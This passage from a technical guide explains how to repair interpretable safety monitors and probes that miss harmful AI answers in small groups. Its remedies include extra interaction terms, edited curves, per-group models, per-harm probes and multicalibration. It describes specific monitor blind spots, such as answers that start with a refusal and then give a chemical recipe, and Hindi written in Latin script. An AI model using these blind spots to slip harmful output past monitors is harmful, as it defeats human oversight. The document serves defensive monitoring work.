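The developer may already have trained a better model and rejected it. As the theory of the Rashomon set implies, models with nearly the same overall error can differ greatly on a small group. The developer can take advantage of this in four steps:

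1. Train many models of the same readable form, varying the penalties, the random seed and the features on offer.
2. Keep those whose overall error is within a set tolerance of the best, say half a percentage point.
3. Measure recall and the false alarm rate for each named group, and choose the model with the best worst-group recall among those with acceptable false alarm rates.
4. Test the chosen model on new cases.

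This adds nothing for reviewers to read, but the fourth step is essential. Suppose 100 models each have a true recall of 80% on a group, and the developer compares them on 20 harmful cases from that group. If the models' errors are independent, there is about a 69% chance that at least one model catches all 20 by luck. With 200 harmful cases, the highest score would probably be about 87%.

The method also fails if every model in the set misses the group, which becomes more likely under a strict size limit.

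### Extra terms and edited curves

None of the remedies so far can fix the chemistry monitor's failure on answers that open with a refusal and then supply the recipe, because the failure depends on a combination of features. Such an answer, with at least six steps and three hazardous substances, had a score of −2.3, or a probability of 9%. Adding 1.7 whenever a refusal and at least six steps occur together would cancel the effect of the refusal and raise the score to −0.6, or 35%. At a threshold of 30%, the monitor would then flag the answer.

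The same term also affects harmless answers. A chatbot might refuse a request and then give six steps for cleaning up a spill of one named chemical. The term raises the probability for that answer from 2% to 11%, which is still below the threshold. Reviewers should work through a few such cases by hand whenever a developer adds a combined term.

If the automatic search misses the pair, the developer can add it to the model manually. InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* shows how to turn off the search and supply two-way and three-way terms instead. The supplied list replaces the automatic selection, so the developer should first note which pairs the search found and include the useful ones.

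A table for a pair of features is harder to check than a curve for one feature. With 64 bins per feature, the table has 4,096 cells, so 10,000 cases average about 2.4 per cell. For a known group, a single yes/no feature such as "refusal and at least six steps" is easier to read.

Developers can also edit a curve directly after training, as Caruana and colleagues did when they removed the misleading benefit of asthma. Editing is the right remedy when the training labels are wrong or reflect a treatment that the model's users might withhold, because retraining on the same labels would bring the error back. InterpretML has functions that rescale a term, delete it or force its curve to rise or fall steadily. Its documentation recommends imposing a steady rise after training, because during training a correlated feature could compensate for the restriction and hide the problem. This edit changes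 only one curve, so any pair that includes the same feature can still break the pattern.

The company could add a constant to the score of every answer in Hindi written in Latin script. In the audit, the monitor missed 62 of 200 harmful Hindi answers and wrongly flagged only 4 of 1,000 harmless ones, so the company could allow more false alarms to reduce the misses. Suppose adding 0.7 to the log-odds reduces the misses to 26 and raises the false alarms to 17. The 95% intervals are then 9.0% to 18.4% for the miss rate and 1.1% to 2.7% for the false-alarm rate, both within the company's limits.

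However, the company chose the 0.7 by looking at these 1,200 answers, so it needs new answers to confirm the result. The edit also depends on software that can detect Hindi in Latin script. The edit can only recover harmful answers that score near the threshold, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the scores within the group. If harmful and harmless Hindi answers have similar scores, the monitor needs better features.

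### Separate models for separate groups

A group may differ in too many ways for a few extra terms to capture. Fitting a separate model for each group allows every effect to differ, but reviewers then have several models to read, and the smallest group's model is fitted on the least data.

Tan and colleagues developed a compromise called G-FIGS and tested it on children in emergency departments. Doctors assess children under two differently, partly because children that young can't describe their symptoms. G-FIGS first estimates each child's probability of being under two from the other features. It then trains a small sum of decision trees for each age group on all the children, weighting each child by the estimated probability of being in that group. An older child who resembles the younger ones therefore counts heavily in training the younger group's model.

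The researchers compared G-FIGS with one shared model and with fully separate ones. They set each model's threshold to reach a required recall and measured specificity, the share of uninjured children that the model correctly cleared:

| Injury | Required recall | One shared model | Separate models | G-FIGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 92% | 23.8% | 39.9% | 42.0% |
| Brain | 96% | 12.1% | 17.5% | 14.7% |
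| Neck (spine) | 92% | 39.1% | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| Neck (spine) | 96% | 24.2% | 20.1% | 28.4% |
| Abdomen | 92% | 32.1% | 18.8% | 29.7% |
| Abdomen | 96% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

Separate models for each age group helped with brain injuries, but at 92% recall they did much worse than the shared model on abdominal injuries. The abdominal data contained only 203 injured children, and splitting them by age left too few for each model. G-FIGS was usually best.

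Another compromise is a shared model with extra terms for how each group differs. Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir (2024), in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*, call their version FAIR. It gives the largest group ordinary linear coefficients β1 and gives every other group k a set of differences βk. It minimises

(1/n1)·Σ(y − x·β1)² + Σk (1/nk)·Σ(y − x·(β1 + βk))² + Σk λk·|βk|

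where nk is the size of group k, λk is its own lasso penalty and |βk| is the sum of its absolute coefficients. The penalty sets many of the differences to zero, so reviewers get a short list of the ways in which a small group departs from the main one.

Smolyak and colleagues predicted how long patients with diabetes stayed in hospital, using 2,000 respiratory patients and 200 with injuries. FAIR predicted better for the injured patients than separate models for each group or one model with a single term for group. The differences it found between the groups were also plausible. For example, arriving by transfer lengthened the predicted stay for injured patients but not for respiratory patients, perhaps because hospitals transfer the most serious injuries.

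FAIR was not the best method for the respiratory patients. One reason may be its weights of 1/nk, which give both groups the same total weight and so add noise to the coefficients the groups share, like the weight of 199 above. The researchers suggest using a separate model for the large group. They tested FAIR only on numerical outcomes, so it is closer to a ready-made grader than to a monitor. The number of coefficients also grows quickly, reaching 341 for 30 features and 11 groups before the penalty removes any.

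### One probe for each kind of harm

For activation probes, the equivalent is to train one probe per kind of harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B for categories such as racial hate, weapons and employment scams. They combined the probes by taking the highest of the 55 probabilities, so a rare kind of harm doesn't have to share weights with common ones.

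Each probe had only ten harmful prompts from its category and ten ordinary instructions for comparison. Mean accuracy was 90% on data held back from the same sources. When the researchers combined the probes and tested them on harmful prompts from another collection and on school maths problems, mean accuracy across the model's layers was 65%. The 90% figure is weak evidence because the researchers held back a tenth of the data. If they split it by prompt, each category's test had one harmful prompt, and if they split it by token, the test could contain parts of the training prompts.

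Shah and colleagues also found that, in all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the 55 probes' weights. The probes therefore seem to detect mostly what all the harmful prompts had in common, rather than the separate kinds of harm they are named after. If one probe misses a kind of harm, the others may well miss it too.

The probes' category names are therefore a poor guide for reviewers. In one comparison, the weapons and data theft probes shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". A reviewer should check that each probe scores its own kind of harm higher than the other probes do, because otherwise the category names add no information.

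Taking the maximum can also increase false alarms. If 55 probes each wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts and their errors are independent, together they flag 42%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could wrongly flag only about 0.018%, and estimating a rate that low requires many thousands of harmless prompts. Nearly identical probes would make mostly the same errors and raise fewer false alarms, but there would be little reason to use 55 of them. Separate probes are more promising when the developer has hundreds of varied examples of each kind of harm.

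### Correcting the scores afterwards

The last remedy keeps the original model unchanged and adds a second one to correct its scores. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the cases it scores at 30% are positive. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each of many overlapping groups. The monitor described earlier scored prompts in two dialects at 30%, when 50% were positive in one dialect and 10% in the other, so it was calibrated overall but not in either dialect. Multicalibration would move its scores to 50% and 10%.

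Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The developer names the features that might define groups, such as age and country, but doesn't have to list the groups. The method then works as follows:

1. Split the labelled data into a training part and a validation part.
2. Add the model's current score to each case as an extra feature.
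3. Train a set of small boosted trees to predict how far each log-odds score should move. Because the trees can split on the score as well as on the other features, they can find errors such as "too low for Spanish answers that score between 20% and 40%".
4. Add the corrections, then multiply all the log-odds by one constant chosen to reduce the error further.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new scores, since correcting one group may have made an overlapping one worse. Stop when the log-loss on the validation part no longer falls.
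6. Retrain on all the data with the number of rounds that worked best.

Tax and colleagues tested this method on 11 public datasets with logistic regression as the original model. It reduced their measure of multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 12% for the better of two earlier methods. When they measured the error only on groups that the earlier methods had received in advance, the reductions were 54% and 51%. The advantage is therefore largest when the developer cannot name the groups. At Meta, the method improved log-loss for 88.7% of 120 models in use, though the paper doesn't report recall for the worst-off groups.

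The default settings also limit what the method can do for rare groups. Each leaf needs at least 160 training cases, and the sum of p(1 − p) over those cases, where p is the current score, must be at least 20. A case scored at 1% adds about 0.01 to this sum, so a leaf of such cases needs about 2,000 of them. If a monitor gives 1% to a few hundred harmful answers of a rare kind, the correction can't treat them separately. This rule stops the trees from pushing low scores towards zero after finding no positive cases by chance, but it also makes confident misses the hardest errors to correct.

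Measures of multicalibration can also overlook small groups. Suppose a model scores everyone at 30%, but the true rate is 50% in a group of 50 people and 31% among 50,000 others:

| Measure | Group of 50 | Other 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Error multiplied by share of all cases | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Error within the group | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Error divided by its chance variation | 3.1 | 4.9 |

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out that the first measure can be small for a small group even when the error within that group is large, so the paper also reports the second. But the second can be high by chance, and *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that measures that ignore chance variation are mostly noise. Tax and colleagues use the third, which ranks a one-point error in the group of 50,000 above a 20-point error in the group of 50. A reviewer who wants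 to protect small groups should ask for the error within each group, with an interval.

Correction is not always worthwhile. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that some models had low multicalibration error before correction, although most benefited from it. *Measuring multi-calibration* found that isotonic regression, a much simpler method that adjusts all scores with one rising curve, was a strong competitor. In tests by Tax and colleagues, it reduced the error by only about 10%.

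Multicalibration also doesn't guarantee that a monitor catches anything. If 5% of the answers in a group are harmful and the monitor gives every answer in the group a score of 5%, it is perfectly calibrated for the group but misses every harmful answer at a threshold of 30%.

This remedy makes the model harder to read than any of the others do. By default, each round adds as many as 94 trees, and one of the public datasets needed 35 rounds, or about 3,300 trees. The original curves no longer determine the final score, so they can mislead a reader. A developer who needs a readable model can instead use the correction to find what the GAM misses. For example, if the trees consistently raise the scores of refusals with numbered steps, the developer can add a term for that combination, retrain the GAM and discard the trees.

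### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right correction depends on why the model misses the group, and the wrong one can make the model worse. For example, if no feature identifies the group, giving its members more weight raises everyone's scores.

| Cause of the miss | Remedy to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty excludes a rare feature | Lower the penalty for that feature, or give the group a small extra weight | False alarms within the group; useless features that got in |
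| Greedy training or early stopping neglects the feature | Cyclic training; group members in both training and validation data | Number of cases behind each new step in the curve |
| A wide bin or merged category hides the group | Cut points set by hand; a lower minimum category size | Whether the new bin has enough cases to trust |
| The training data contain too few of the group's cases | Collect harmful and harmless cases from the group | Error rates on separate, naturally written cases |
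| The harm depends on a combination of features | A named pairwise or three-way term | Harmless cases with the same combination |
| The scores are too low across the whole group | A constant for the group; multicalibration if there are many such groups | Both error rates on new cases; misses far below the threshold |
| Many features work differently in the group | Terms for the group's differences, or G-FIGS | Whether the shared effects have become less accurate |
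| Missing values have a special meaning | Separate terms for missing values, as in M-GAM | Whether the reasons for missing values have changed |
| The labels are misleading | Correct the labels or edit the curve | Correlated features that carry the same error |
| A probe averages away a short harmful passage | Score the worst passage, and train on long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
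| No feature distinguishes the group's harmful cases | A new feature or a different kind of model | Recall on the group, starting again from the audit |
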